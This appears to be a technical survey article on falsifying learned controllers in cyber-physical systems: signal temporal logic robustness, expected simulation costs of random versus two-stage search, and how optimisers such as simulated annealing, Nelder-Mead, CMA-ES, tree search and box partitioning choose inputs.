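# Finding falsifying inputs for learned control systems by combining global and local search

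## What it means to falsify a learned controller

Falsification is a way of finding faults in a control system by simulation. An engineer writes down a requirement, such as that a car's speed stays at or below 60 km/h for 30 seconds, and a search program simulates the system on one input after another until a run violates the requirement. The input that causes the violation is called a falsifying input or, in much of the literature, a counterexample. The systems under test are cyber-physical systems, such as cars, aircraft, chemical reactors and pacemakers, in which software controls a physical process.

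Most falsification methods were developed for conventional controllers, whose designers chose the control law explicitly. In *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI*, Song, Lyu and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to control nine industrial systems and found the existing methods inadequate for them. A learned controller gets its behaviour from training, and the inputs that make it fail may be rare and scattered. Many methods therefore search in two stages. A global stage samples the whole input space to find regions likely to contain failures, and a local stage changes one candidate from those regions step by step until it violates the requirement. Both stages use the same numerical score for each simulated run, and much of the difficulty comes from how that score behaves.

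### The closed loop

The physical part of a control system is called the plant. Sensors measure the plant's state, and the controller uses these measurements and any external inputs to compute a command. The command changes the plant's state, which the sensors then measure again.

In adaptive cruise control, one of the nine systems, the plant is a car following another car. The car should hold the driver's chosen cruising speed as long as the gap to the lead car exceeds a safe distance. When the gap is too short, it should follow the lead car's speed. The controller outputs an acceleration command. The external input, the part of the loop a tester can choose, is the lead car's acceleration. *Mosaic* (Xie, Song and colleagues, 2023) describes the same loop in more detail, with a sampler that takes readings at discrete moments and a data holder that turns the controller's separate decisions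 into a continuous command.

Developers train such a controller either to imitate a conventional one or by reinforcement learning, which tries out actions and adjusts the network to increase the reward. In Song and colleagues' cruise controller, the reward falls when the car violates the safe distance and rises as its speed nears the set speed. Training with this reward doesn't guarantee that the car will keep the safe distance however a lead car brakes, so the trained controller still needs testing against the requirement itself.

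The test also has to cover the whole loop. If the network brakes a little late, the gap shrinks, and the next sensor reading is one that a better controller would never have produced. Errors that look harmless on single readings can build up this way. Yaghoubi and Fainekos (2018), in *Gray-box Adversarial Testing for Control Systems with Machine Learning Component*, write the loop as a single differential equation, which in simplified form is

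ẋ = f(x, w, NN(x, w))

Here x is the plant's state, ẋ is its rate of change, w is the external input, and NN is the network's output, which may also depend on earlier values of x and w. The tester chooses w and the starting state, and the equation determines everything else.

### Requirements in signal temporal logic

A program can score a run only against a requirement it can evaluate, and signal temporal logic (STL) is a common language for writing such requirements. STL formulas are built from inequalities about signals at one moment, such as speed ≤ 60. "And" has its ordinary meaning, and "A implies B" fails only when A holds and B does not. "Always" and "eventually" apply over a time window. "Always" over [0, 30] means at every moment of the first 30 seconds, and "eventually" means at least one moment in that window. Xie and colleagues write the speed limit for the cruise-control car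 as always[0,30] (speed ≤ 60).

Real requirements combine these words. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) lists the requirements used in a yearly competition between falsification tools. For a steam condenser under a neural-network controller, the pressure must always lie between 87 and 87.5 from second 30 to second 35. For a car with automatic transmission, if the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds, the speed must stay below 35 for the first 4 of those seconds. The operators also nest. For a levitating magnet whose position a neural network controls, whenever the magnet strays too far from its reference position, a 1-second stretch within tolerance must begin within 2 seconds.

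### Robustness

A yes-or-no verdict gives a search little guidance, because nearly every run passes and the verdict doesn't show how close a passing run came to failing. Robustness replaces the verdict with a number that is positive when the run satisfies the requirement and negative when it violates it. The further the run is from switching between the two, the larger the number's magnitude. *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals* (Donzé and Maler, 2010) defines robustness for STL by starting with the smallest parts of the formula and working up, reformulating an earlier measure by Georgios Fainekos and George Pappas.

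| Formula | Robustness |
|---|---|
| speed ≤ 60, at one moment | 60 − speed |
| not A | minus the robustness of A |
| A and B | the smaller of the two values |
| A or B | the larger of the two values |
| A implies B | the larger of minus A's value and B's value |
| always A, over a window | the minimum of A's value over the window |
| eventually A, over a window | the maximum of A's value over the window |

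The row for "implies" follows from the others, since "A implies B" is the same statement as "not A, or B".

If the requirement is that speed never exceeds 60 within 30 seconds, a run with sampled speeds of 55, 58 and 62 has margins of 60 − 55 = 5, 60 − 58 = 2 and 60 − 62 = −2. "Always" takes the minimum, so the robustness is −2 and the run violates the requirement. If the requirement were instead that speed eventually drops to 56 or less, the margins would be 1, −2 and −6. The robustness would be their maximum, 1, and the run would pass.

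"Implies" is less intuitive. Suppose that in the transmission example the engine peaks at 2,900 revolutions and the car reaches a speed of 36 in the first 4 seconds. The "if" part has robustness 100 and the "then" part −1, so the whole has the larger of −100 and −1, which is −1, and the requirement is violated. If the engine peaks at 3,100 instead, with the same speed, the value rises to 100, because the "if" part no longer holds and the requirement is satisfied by default. The speed no longer affects the score, partly because engine revolutions come in much larger numbers, which is known as the scale problem.

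The number's magnitude also has a precise meaning. *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals* (Fainekos and Pappas, 2009) defines a signal's robustness as the size of the disturbance it can tolerate before its verdict changes, and proves that rules of this kind may understate that size but don't overstate it. In the worked case, shifting every speed by less than 2 cannot make the run satisfy the requirement.

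All this assumes that the samples represent the run faithfully. Simulators and monitors work with discrete moments, so *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (2026) discretises continuous runs before scoring them. If the car in the example had touched 63 between two samples, the true robustness would be −3. A missed peak makes a run look safer than it was when the requirement uses "always", and it can produce a false alarm when the requirement uses "eventually". This happens in practice. Khandait and colleagues report that their validation rejected some results from FalCAuN, which ignores behaviour between observed points. Fainekos and Pappas give conditions under which samples suffice, mainly that the signal must not move further between two samples than the robustness computed from the samples.

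### From a signal to a vector

An input signal has a value at every instant, which is too many values for a program to search over directly. Researchers usually represent the signal with a short list of values, called control points, and a rule for filling in the time between them, either by holding each value constant or by drawing a curve through them. The list is a vector whose length is the dimension of the search.

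*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) gives an example using the automatic-transmission car, simulated for 50 seconds. Seven control points set the throttle, each between 0 and 100, and three set the brake, each between 0 and 325, so a candidate input is a vector of ten numbers. The requirement is that speed stays at or below 120 for the first 20 seconds. Full throttle at the first three throttle points, with every other value zero, gives a top speed of 119.6 in those 20 seconds and a robustness of +0.42, computed before rounding the speed. Full throttle at all seven points, with no brake, gives a top speed of 120.2 and a robustness of −0.21, so this input falsifies the requirement.

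The dimension varies widely between systems. In the constrained version of the competition's benchmarks, the levitating magnet needs three numbers, while a chain of five cars needs forty, because throttle and brake have 20 segments each. A third benchmark, an aircraft that must avoid the ground, has no input signal, and the search runs over its initial roll, pitch and yaw.

The choice of control points also limits which failures the search can find, because it excludes any failure that needs the input to change faster than the control points allow. One transmission requirement is that the car stays in first gear for 2.5 seconds after shifting into it. Khandait and colleagues list results on this requirement for Part-X, an optimiser that splits the input space into regions, under two input formats. Part-X found no violation in ten attempts when the input was a smooth curve through the control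 points, but it found one in every attempt with piecewise constant inputs, after 13.3 simulations on average. The car and the requirement were the same in both cases, but the number of control points may have differed, so the smooth curve may not fully explain the difference.

With the input reduced to a vector p, falsification becomes a minimisation problem:

minimise ρ(φ, M(p)) over all allowed p

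where M(p) is the run that the simulator produces from p, φ is the requirement and ρ is the robustness. The basic algorithm that Song and colleagues describe is a loop. It proposes an input in the light of all earlier inputs and their scores, simulates it, computes the robustness and remembers the lowest value so far. It stops at the first negative value, or when the simulation budget runs out. The true minimum doesn't matter: −0.21 refutes the requirement just as well as −20 would.

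### Why the function is awkward to minimise

Suppose a run has a speed peak of 59 and a later one of 57, and the limit is 60. Some change to the input lowers the earlier peak and raises the later one. At first the robustness rises, because it depends only on the higher peak, which is falling. Once the later peak becomes the higher one, the robustness falls, perhaps below zero. A search that only moves downhill would reject the initial rise and miss any violation beyond it.

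That small example shows two standard difficulties. The function is non-convex, meaning roughly that it can have separate valleys, some with floors above zero. It also has a kink where one peak takes over from the other, and it has no derivative there, though smooth approximations of robustness exist for searches that need one. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues attribute both difficulties to the nesting of minimum and maximum and the complexity of the simulated system. Learned controllers seem to make the valleys a bigger problem. Xie and colleagues say traditional falsification is ineffective on such systems because it easily falls into a local optimum.

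Elsewhere the function is flat. In the 120 speed-limit case, the last two throttle points come well after the 20-second window, so changing them doesn't affect the score. The function can also be flat because robustness doesn't measure how close a signal comes to missing a deadline. Donzé and Maler compare three signals that must rise above zero at some point within a window. One is positive for a large part of the window, another has a single short spike, and the last only just meets the deadline. All three have the same maximum and therefore the same robustness, even though a slight delay would make the last one a violation.

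Robustness can also jump when an input changes only slightly. For example, a slightly higher throttle value can trigger a gear shift, which changes the gear by a whole step. Part-X therefore assumes only that robustness is locally continuous.

Each value requires a simulation. The competition allows 1,500 simulations per attempt, which is manageable for a model that runs in seconds. But some industrial models take hours per run, and even at one hour each, 1,500 consecutive runs would take about two months. Researchers therefore focus mainly on the number of simulations and less on the search program's own computing time.

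### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

How a search can handle such a function depends on what the tester knows about the system. A tester with black-box access sees only inputs and outputs, and has to run more simulations to learn anything about the function's slope. For example, estimating the slope by nudging each of ten control points in turn takes ten extra runs.

Grey-box access also gives the tester linearisations, which approximate the loop near a given moment of a run by ẋ = Ax + Bw, where A and B are constant matrices. Yaghoubi and Fainekos use a series of these along a run to work out how to change the whole input signal so that the run moves closer to violation. They need neither the plant's equations nor the network's architecture, because Simulink, the modelling environment in which engineers build many of these systems, can supply the linearisations. The method requires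 the network's activation functions to be smooth. A tester with only black-box access can approximate the matrices numerically from simulations, but this is slower and less accurate.

With white-box access, the tester knows the plant's equations and the network's weights. But *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) classifies a system as a black box if its model is unknown or too complex to reason about explicitly, and it includes networks with millions of weights in this class even when every weight is known.

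Formal verification needs white-box knowledge of the system. It aims to prove that no allowed input breaks the requirement, which would be the better result where achievable. For systems with continuous states, the problem is in most cases undecidable, as Fainekos and Pappas note, so no algorithm can settle every instance. Even where a proof is possible in principle, Corso and colleagues observe that the method often scales badly to large systems because it must account for every possible execution. In 2018 Yaghoubi and Fainekos judged that formal methods could not yet handle control systems with networks more general than feed-forward ones, which have no internal memory. Verification tools now have a yearly competition whose benchmarks include feed-forward controllers in closed loops. But these tools need a mathematical model of the system, so a tester who has only a simulator, or a network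 too large to analyse, has to search for failures instead.

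## When two stages need fewer simulations than one

The simplest baseline is uniform random sampling, which draws inputs evenly from the allowed range and simulates each one until a run violates the requirement. A two-stage search needs fewer simulations when landing near a falsifying input is much easier than landing on one, and the local stage can cover the remaining distance in few simulations.

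### The expected cost of each strategy

Let p be the share of allowed inputs that falsify the requirement, and let E be the average number of simulations until a random draw hits one. Every draw costs one simulation, and with probability 1 − p the search is back where it started, so

E = 1 + (1 − p)E

which gives E = 1/p. If p = 0.00001, random sampling needs 100,000 simulations on average. This p counts inputs and ignores how often they arise in use. The failure probability that Corso and colleagues define is a different quantity, because it weights each input by its likelihood. A failure that only bizarre driving can trigger may have a large p and almost never happen on the road.

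The basin of a local search is the set of starting inputs from which it ends at a falsifying input. The basin may be much larger than the set of falsifying inputs. Let q be the share of inputs in the basin and L the number of simulations per local search. Simulating a random seed and then running the local search takes 1 + L simulations and succeeds with probability q, so by the same reasoning the expected number of simulations is (1 + L)/q. With q = 0.01 and L = 50, that's 51/0.01 = 5,100.

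Local search from random seeds is therefore cheaper than random sampling only if

q/p > 1 + L

In the example, the basin is 1,000 times as large as the set of falsifying inputs. Two stages would need no more simulations than one even if the basin were only 51 times as large as that set.

Most of the 5,100 simulations still go to waste. The search tries 100 seeds on average, and 99 of them lie outside the basin. A filter can cut this waste by looking at the result of the seed's own simulation, for instance at whether its robustness is low, and deciding whether to start a local search at all. Suppose the filter passes a share r of the seeds in the basin and a share f of the others. Each seed then costs one simulation, plus L more with probability rq + f(1 − q), and it leads to a failure with probability rq. The expected cost becomes

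(1 + L(rq + f(1 − q)))/(rq)

With r = 0.8 and f = 0.05, the search simulates 125 seeds on average and starts a local search from about 7 of them, for a total of 484 simulations.

| Strategy | Expected simulations | q = 0.01 | q = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random sampling | 1/p | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Local search from every seed | (1 + L)/q | 5,100 | 510,000 |
| Local search from filtered seeds | (1 + L(rq + f(1 − q)))/(rq) | 484 | 43,797 |

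In the last column, the basin is only ten times as large as the set of falsifying inputs, and unfiltered local search needs five times as many simulations as random sampling. With the filter, the calculated number is still lower than for random sampling, but only if the filter stays equally accurate for a basin that is 100 times rarer. That seems optimistic for a filter learned from simulations, because its training data would contain 100 times fewer examples of good seeds.

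Averages don't show how often each strategy would find a failure within a fixed budget. With the competition's 1,500 simulations and q = 0.01, random sampling would find one in about 1.5% of attempts, unfiltered local search in about 25%, and filtered local search in about 95%.

### How good the filter has to be

Setting the filtered cost below the unfiltered cost and rearranging gives a surprisingly weak condition:

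r − f > (1 − r)/(L(1 − q))

In the example, the right-hand side is about 0.004. A filter that passes 80% of the good seeds would save simulations even if it passed 79% of the bad ones, because rejecting a bad seed saves 50 simulations and replacing a lost good seed takes relatively few.

Even with a perfect filter (r = 1 and f = 0), the search still has to sample a seed from the basin, so the expected number of simulations can't fall below 1/q + L. That is 150 when q = 0.01 and 10,050 when q = 0.0001. Going lower requires a local search with a larger basin or a way to reject seeds before simulating them. If a surrogate could make the same decisions as the filter without simulation, rejected seeds would require no simulations, and the 484 would drop to about 367.

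Filtering by score has a counterpart in the theory of combinatorial optimisation, which covers problems such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities. *Minimal Conditions for Beneficial Neighbourhood Search and Local Descent* (Wallace, 2024) analyses a search that draws random solutions until one is better than a threshold, then improves it by trying its neighbours. Neighbours are more likely than new random draws to be improvements when they tend to have scores similar to the current solution's and that solution is already good enough that better ones are rare in the space as a whole. In Wallace's experiments, the best threshold became stricter as the target approached the optimum.

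Local search needs neighbouring solutions to have similar scores. Wallace's *Minimal Conditions for Beneficial Local Search* (2021) describes the extreme case of shuffling the scores among all the solutions. The number of good solutions stays the same, but a solution's score no longer helps predict its neighbours' scores, so no local search can outperform random sampling on average. Robustness functions are rarely that bad, but the flat stretches and jumps described earlier bring them closer to this case.

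### What the formulas assume

The formulas assume that all draws are independent. This assumption fails when the global stage uses earlier results to choose its next seeds, usually to raise q as the search proceeds.

They also use a fixed L, although real local searches stop early when they succeed or get stuck. This matters little, because the average number of simulations per local search can replace L.

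It is fair to assume that a local search succeeds from every seed in the basin if it always takes the same path from the same seed. But many local searches involve chance, so the same seed may succeed on one try and fail on the next. If a seed in the basin succeeds only half the time, the number of simulations that unfiltered local search needs doubles to 10,200.

The assumption most favorable to two stages is that building the filter takes no simulations. If training it takes T simulations, the total is T + 484, so in the example two stages need fewer simulations than one only if T is below about 4,600. That limit is three times the number of simulations the competition allows for one attempt. Training a filter is easier to justify if several searches can share it.

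An average like r = 0.8 can also hide a systematic error. The filter might pass 80% of the seeds in every basin, or it might pass all the seeds in one large basin and none in a smaller one. Finding some failure takes the same number of simulations on average in both cases, but in the second case the search will never find the failure in the smaller basin.

Finally, p has to be greater than zero, so the falsifying inputs must fill some volume. Random sampling would never find a failure at a single isolated point. In *Stochastic Local Search for Falsification of Hybrid Systems*, Deshmukh, Jin and colleagues call a violation robust if all sufficiently similar inputs also violate the requirement. They prove that the probability of their search finding such a violation tends to 1 as its limits on effort grow.

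Nobody knows p or q before a search, so an engineer can't choose a strategy just by checking the break-even condition. The formulas are more useful for explaining why a method does well on one system and badly on another.

### Why failures get rarer with dimension

Suppose an input has ten control points and violates the requirement only if all ten lie in the top fifth of their ranges. Then p = (1/5)^10, or about one in ten million. With three control points, p would be one in 125.

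The same multiplication applies whenever several conditions must hold together. In *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)*, Khandait, Biswas and colleagues (2026) consider failures that concentrate in a small region of inputs. A random draw lands in that region with probability δ, and even there a failure occurs with only a small probability ε. They prove that the expected number of samples needed to find a failure is on the order of 1/(δε). One of their examples is a tractor with a trailer, where the requirement to be falsified is that the vehicle never reaches its parking goal. A falsifying input must first steer the vehicle near the goal, then bring its position and the angles of both tractor and trailer within tolerance.

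In one model that Deshmukh and colleagues tested, eight inputs range from 0 to 100, and the failure occurs only when four specific inputs are below 10 and the other four are above 90. A random draw meets all eight conditions with probability 10^−8. Their local search found the failure after 233 simulations when they restricted the eight inputs to the values 0, 10, 90 and 100. The restriction itself helped. Only one of the four values satisfies each condition, so a random pick from the grid succeeds about once in 65,536 tries, some 1,500 times more often than a random draw from the full range.

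Basins also shrink as dimension grows, but they may shrink more slowly. If a local search with L = 50 succeeds whenever every control point starts in the top half of its range, q is 1 in 8 with three control points and 1 in 1,024 with ten. With three control points, random sampling needs 125 simulations and local search from random seeds needs 408. With ten, random sampling needs about 9.8 million and local search needs about 52,000.

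This calculation probably makes local search look better than it is. Estimating a slope by nudging takes more simulations with more control points, so L rises as well. The basin may also shrink faster than in the example. *Iterated Local Search*, which deals with combinatorial problems, explains that random restarts fail on large instances because, as instances grow, the results of local search cluster more tightly around a value that is a fixed percentage worse than the optimum. Restarting then keeps producing mediocre results, so the search needs a better way to choose seeds.

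Only the control points that matter for the requirement count towards this effect. For example, the last two throttle points in the 120 speed-limit case do not change p. A system with forty control points can be easy to falsify if the failure depends on only two of them.

### How single optimisers choose the next input

An engineer can give the whole budget to one gradient-free optimiser instead of splitting the search into stages. The falsification toolbox Breach offers three that are common in this literature: simulated annealing, a version of Nelder-Mead, and CMA-ES (*Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Robustness-Guided Black-Box Checking*, 2020).

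**Simulated annealing** keeps one current input. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems*, use a version that works as follows:

1. Simulate a random input and compute its robustness.
2. Change the input slightly and simulate the result.
3. If the robustness fell, move to the new input. If it rose by Δ, move anyway with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T is a number called the temperature.
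4. Lower the temperature and return to step 2. After a set number of rounds, start again from a new random input.

At T = 4, the search accepts an input whose robustness is worse by 2 about 61% of the time, which lets it climb out of a valley. At T = 0.5, it accepts such an input only about 2% of the time, so an annealing run that has cooled in a valley whose floor is above zero will stay there until the next restart. On flat ground, Δ is zero, so the search accepts every change and wanders at random. The temperature must also suit the units of the requirement. For engine revolutions, a worsening of 100 is small, but at T = 4 its acceptance probability is e^(−25), so the search practically never moves uphill.

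**Nelder-Mead** keeps one more input than there are control points. With two control points, it keeps three inputs, which form a triangle. At each step it reflects the worst corner, the one with the highest robustness, through the midpoint of the others and tests the result as a replacement. Suppose the throttle pairs (20, 20), (40, 20) and (20, 40) have robustness 12, 8 and 9. The worst is (20, 20), the midpoint of the other two is (30, 30), and the reflection is (40, 40). If that input has a robustness of 4, lower than any so far, the method also tests (50, 50), which is further in the same direction, and keeps the better of the two. If the reflection is no improvement, the method tests a point closer to the midpoint. If that fails too, it moves the other corners halfway towards the best one.

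The triangle can thus stretch along a slope and shrink into a valley. Once it has shrunk around a valley floor above zero, it cannot get out. With many control points, the shape can also become so thin that it hardly moves in some directions, even when a better input lies there. On flat ground, no reflection improves the result, so the shape keeps shrinking in place.

**CMA-ES** (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) draws a group of inputs from a bell-shaped distribution. *BEACON* (Yancosek and Baheri, 2024) describes a simplified form that simulates the group, ranks the inputs by robustness and keeps the best few. The algorithm then centres the next distribution on their average and fits its width and direction to their spread. In the paper's experiments, each group has 20 inputs, and the best 5 shape the next group. The covariance matrix records which control points vary together,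 so if the best inputs combine high throttle with low brake, the next group will contain more such combinations.

Suppose the search varies a single throttle value, a group consists of 30, 45, 60 and 75, and the best two are 60 and 75. The next distribution has its centre at 67.5 and a standard deviation of 7.5. If the only failures lie near a throttle of 20, they are more than six standard deviations away, and the search will almost certainly miss them. The full CMA-ES algorithm narrows less abruptly, because it carries over information from earlier groups and controls its step size separately, but it can converge on the wrong local minimum in the same way. Where the objective is flat, the ranking is arbitrary and the distribution drifts. But because CMA-ES uses only the ranking, changing the objective's units doesn't affect it, whereas it does affect annealing.

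These methods are only loosely "pure" optimisers, as researchers sometimes call them when comparing them with two-stage searches. Song and colleagues describe all three as starting with random samples. Annealing moves freely while the temperature is high and becomes a local search as it cools. CMA-ES starts with a wide distribution and narrows it. The classification of these methods is also unsettled. Yancosek and Baheri describe CMA-ES as having a global search strategy, while Dang, in *Semi-formal Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, groups it with annealing and Nelder-Mead as stochastic local search and uses CMA-ES as the local stage of a two-stage method.

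The methods differ mainly in how they move from broad to narrow search. In annealing, a cooling schedule fixes the timing in advance, while in CMA-ES it depends on the spread of the best inputs. A two-stage search decides explicitly when to switch, and it can return to a region it passed over earlier. Annealing with restarts fits the formula for the number of simulations in unfiltered local search fairly well, with L as the number of rounds between restarts, but it has no filter.

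### What random sampling has in its favour

Random sampling has the same chance p of finding a failure on every draw, whatever the earlier draws found. It can't get stuck, and it doesn't need to remember past results. Because the draws are independent, it is easy to calculate a bound on p even when the search finds no failures.

Independent draws can run in parallel on as many machines as are available. *Decentralized Bi-Level Optimization for Cooperative Orbital Transportation of a Rigid Payload* (2026) shows that N workers drawing random restarts independently cut the elapsed time N-fold, and the same holds for single random draws. But the steps of a local search usually have to run one after another, and *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (2024) notes that falsification by optimisation mostly samples this way.

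This can reverse the ranking in the earlier example. With 1,000 machines, random sampling needs about 100 rounds of simultaneous simulations. Unfiltered local search can start from 1,000 seeds at once and will almost certainly succeed, but it takes 51 rounds if its steps are strictly serial. Its 20-fold advantage in simulations therefore becomes a 2-fold advantage in time. With 10,000 machines, random sampling takes about 10 rounds, and local search still takes 51. CMA-ES is less affected because it can simulate all the inputs in a group at once.

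Random sampling also has nothing to tune once the engineer has fixed the input format. Guided methods have settings that matter, and the best values differ between systems. DiffTilt, for example, draws inputs from a generative model and biases the draws towards inputs that look likely to cause a failure. Khandait, Biswas and colleagues tried five strengths for this bias in pilot runs and chose 10 for the tractor and trailer, 20 for the automatic transmission and 100 for a chain of cars. Pilot runs use simulations too, so a fair comparison would count them.

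The shape of the robustness function does not affect random sampling either, because p depends only on which inputs fail. A sampler could work with pass-or-fail verdicts alone. The shape does affect DiffTilt, which failed in every run on two of the four requirements about staying in gear. Many different inputs had the same robustness there, so the method had no guidance.

Since q can't exceed 1, the break-even condition can't be met when p is above 1/(1 + L), or about 2% for L = 50. Random sampling then needs fewer than 51 simulations on average, and local search couldn't reduce that number even if the basin covered the whole input space. It therefore makes sense to begin with a few dozen random simulations. They will probably find a falsifying input if the system is that easy to falsify, and otherwise they can serve as the first seeds.

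## How the global stage flags risky regions

After a few dozen random simulations, the global stage has a list of inputs and their robustness values. It uses this list to decide where to simulate next and which inputs to pass on as seeds. Some methods hardly model the robustness function and rely on trying inputs in a sensible order. Others divide the input space into boxes and compare the values inside them. The most elaborate methods predict the robustness of unsimulated inputs. A good model reduces the number of simulations needed, but every model assumes something about the function, and the flat stretches and jumps described earlier violate some of these assumptions.

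### Coarse inputs first

*Fast Falsification of Hybrid Systems using Probabilistically Adaptive Input* (Ernst, Zhang and Sedwards, 2018) describes a search that tries extreme inputs before intermediate ones. It sorts the possible values of each input into levels. Level 0 contains the two ends of the range, level 1 the midpoint, level 2 the quarter points, and so on. When there are several inputs, the level of a combination is the sum of their levels. With throttle and brake, for example, level 1 puts one at its midpoint and the other at an end of its range. These two inputs have four combinations at level 0, four at level 1, nine at level 2 and 4,352 at level 10.

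The search builds a signal one time segment at a time. For each segment, it draws a level. At the start, each level is half as likely as the one before it, so about half the draws select the extremes. As the search uses up the coarse combinations, finer ones become more likely. It then either tries a new combination from that level or returns to an old one, chosen at random or because it led to low robustness. It drops a partial signal as soon as no continuation could violate the requirement.

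Ernst and colleagues tested the adaptive search on seven requirements for an automatic transmission and a powertrain, with 50 attempts each and at most 300 simulations per attempt. It found a violation in all 350 attempts, compared with 296 for CMA-ES and 214 for random sampling. The gap was widest on the powertrain, where the air-to-fuel ratio must settle within one second of a sharp change in the throttle. The adaptive search needed 3.9 simulations on average there, while CMA-ES needed 121 in its successful attempts. Signals that switch between the two ends of the throttle range contain many sharp changes, which probably explains most of this gap.

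One of the transmission requirements is that the car's speed must be above 40 whenever it is in fourth gear. A run that never reaches fourth gear has infinite robustness, however close it came to shifting, so the robustness score can't guide the search toward fourth gear. CMA-ES falsified this requirement in 6 of 50 attempts, random sampling in 49 and the adaptive search in all 50.

The transmission results make the adaptive search look slightly better than it is, because its coarsest levels used two control points per signal while the other methods always used four. The search also has no local stage, so it can't adjust an input that narrowly misses a violation. Ernst and colleagues believe the method works because falsifying inputs tend to take up a significant part of the input space. That was plausible for the conventional controllers they tested, but it gives less reason to expect the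 method to work on a learned controller whose failures are rare and scattered.

### Searching a tree of input regions

*Two-Layered Falsification of Hybrid Systems Guided by Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2018) adds a numerical optimiser to this step-by-step construction. Monte Carlo tree search grows a tree of decisions and explores promising branches more. Each decision fixes a region of input values for one time segment. In the transmission experiments, the method divides the throttle range into three parts and the brake range into five, giving 15 regions per segment. With five segments, the full tree has 813,616 nodes, and the search visits only 20 to 40 of them.

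To evaluate a new node, an optimiser such as CMA-ES searches for 5 to 15 seconds. It has to stay inside the chosen regions for the early segments but may use the full range for the later ones. The lowest robustness it finds becomes the node's value, and each parent takes the lowest value among its children. Once the search has tried every region at a node, it moves on to the region with the highest value of

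(1 − R/R_max) + c√(2 ln N / n)

where R is the lowest robustness found in the region, R_max is the largest such value in the tree, N is the number of visits to the parent, n is the number of visits to the region and c is a constant that the engineer chooses. The first term favours regions with low robustness, and the second favours regions with few visits.

Suppose R_max is 10 and the parent has 30 visits. Region A has a value of 2 after 8 visits, and region B has a value of 5 after 2 visits. With c = 0.2, A scores 0.98 and B scores 0.87, so the search returns to A. With c = 0.5, A scores 1.26 and B scores 1.42, so the search returns to B. When the tree reaches its size limit, the optimiser runs for a final 300 seconds in the most promising sequence of regions.

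The paper includes a requirement designed to trap an optimiser working alone. The car's speed must either stay below 100 for the first 29 seconds or stay above 65 during the last second. To violate this, the car must reach 100 and then brake to 65 or less. Because the requirement is an "or", its robustness is the larger of the two margins. A run that accelerates to 80 and stays there has margins of 20 and 15, so its robustness is 20. A run that stays at 90 has margins of 10 and 25, so its robustness is 25, even though it is closer to reaching 100. Minimising robustness therefore steers the optimiser away from the high speeds that a violation requires.

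The next table shows how many of ten attempts succeeded on this requirement and on a requirement for the air-to-fuel ratio. That ratio must not stay more than 1% off target for four seconds.

| Method | Speed, alone | Speed, with tree | Air-to-fuel, alone | Air-to-fuel, with tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | 4 | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| Nelder-Mead | 0 | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| Simulated annealing | 0 | 8 | 6 | 8 |
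| Random sampling | 0 | – | 10 | – |

The tree helped every optimiser on both requirements, but random sampling beat all of them on the second. The extra exploration also takes time. On the speed requirement, successful CMA-ES attempts averaged 209 seconds without the tree and 787 seconds with it.

The results also depend heavily on the settings. In a separate test on the speed requirement, annealing with the tree succeeded in one of ten attempts with c = 0.02 and eight of ten with c = 0.2. The main comparison used settings that gave good results across the same requirements, so an engineer should expect somewhat worse results on a new system. A region that contains a failure can also look safe, because the method values each region using short optimiser runs, which may get stuck above zero.

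### Splitting the input space by robustness

*Classification and Coverage-Based Falsification for Embedded Control Systems* (Adimoolam, Dang and colleagues, 2017) uses simulation results to place the boundaries between regions, whereas the tree search fixes its regions in advance. The method starts with one box containing the whole input space. Once a box contains enough simulated inputs (100 in one experiment), the method cuts it in two, separating inputs with below-average robustness from the rest as cleanly as possible.

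A perfect cut rarely exists, so the method looks for the cut with the smallest total error. Each input on the wrong side adds to this error its distance from the cut multiplied by the difference between its robustness and the average robustness. For example, an input that lies 10 throttle units beyond the cut and has a robustness 3 below average adds 30. The idea comes from support vector machines, which separate two classes of points with a boundary and penalise points on the wrong side. This method always cuts at a fixed value of one control point, whereas a support vector machine may tilt its boundary, so the resulting regions are boxes, which are easy to sample evenly.

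The global stage splits its next simulations between boxes with low robustness and boxes it has hardly explored. In the first two experiments, the two criteria had equal weight. A box's average robustness can hide a single very low value, so boxes with such a value get extra samples. If the global stage finds no violation within its time limit, CMA-ES starts from the lowest-robustness inputs in the boxes.

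To measure exploration, Adimoolam and colleagues lay a grid over the input space and divide the logarithm of the number of occupied cells by the logarithm of the total number of cells. In their powertrain experiment, ten control points with ten cells each give 10^10 cells. After 1,000 simulations in different cells, the measure would be 0.3, although only one cell in ten million contains a simulation. The measure is useful for comparing boxes during the search, but it greatly overstates how thoroughly a system has been tested.

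On the powertrain, the method found a violation with all four random seeds (starting values for the random number generator), each time in under 3,000 seconds. CMA-ES alone found no violation within 5,000 seconds, and random sampling that avoided occupied cells succeeded with two of the four seeds. On an automatic transmission, the method succeeded with all four seeds and CMA-ES with two. Adimoolam and colleagues had narrowed the input ranges in both systems to make violations harder to find.

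The results were less clear on an industrial model of a hydrogen fuel cell, where each simulation took one to two minutes. With large grid cells, the method succeeded three times out of four, the same as uniform random sampling. With cells one-fifth as wide, it succeeded only once, because it spent more time close to inputs it had already tried. However, the method's theoretical guarantee assumes small cells. Adimoolam and colleagues prove that the search will find a violation if robustness is continuous, the violation survives small changes to the input, the cells are sufficiently small, and the global stage has enough time.

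The number of boxes also limits how much detail such a map can show. Halving the range of each of ten control points would produce 1,024 boxes. The first powertrain run ended with 30 boxes, so most of them must still have covered the full range of several control points.

*Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Kundu, Gon and Ray, 2025) presents FlexiFal, a tool that makes a similar map with a decision tree. FlexiFal simulates random inputs and fits a tree that predicts robustness through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the second throttle value is above 80. Each path ends in a leaf, whose prediction is the average robustness of the simulated inputs that reach it. FlexiFal selects the leaves with negative predictions, or those closest to zero if there are none, and turns the answers along the path to each one into a box of inputs. It then simulates random inputs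 from the boxes. If none of them violates the requirement, it adds the results to its data and fits a new tree.

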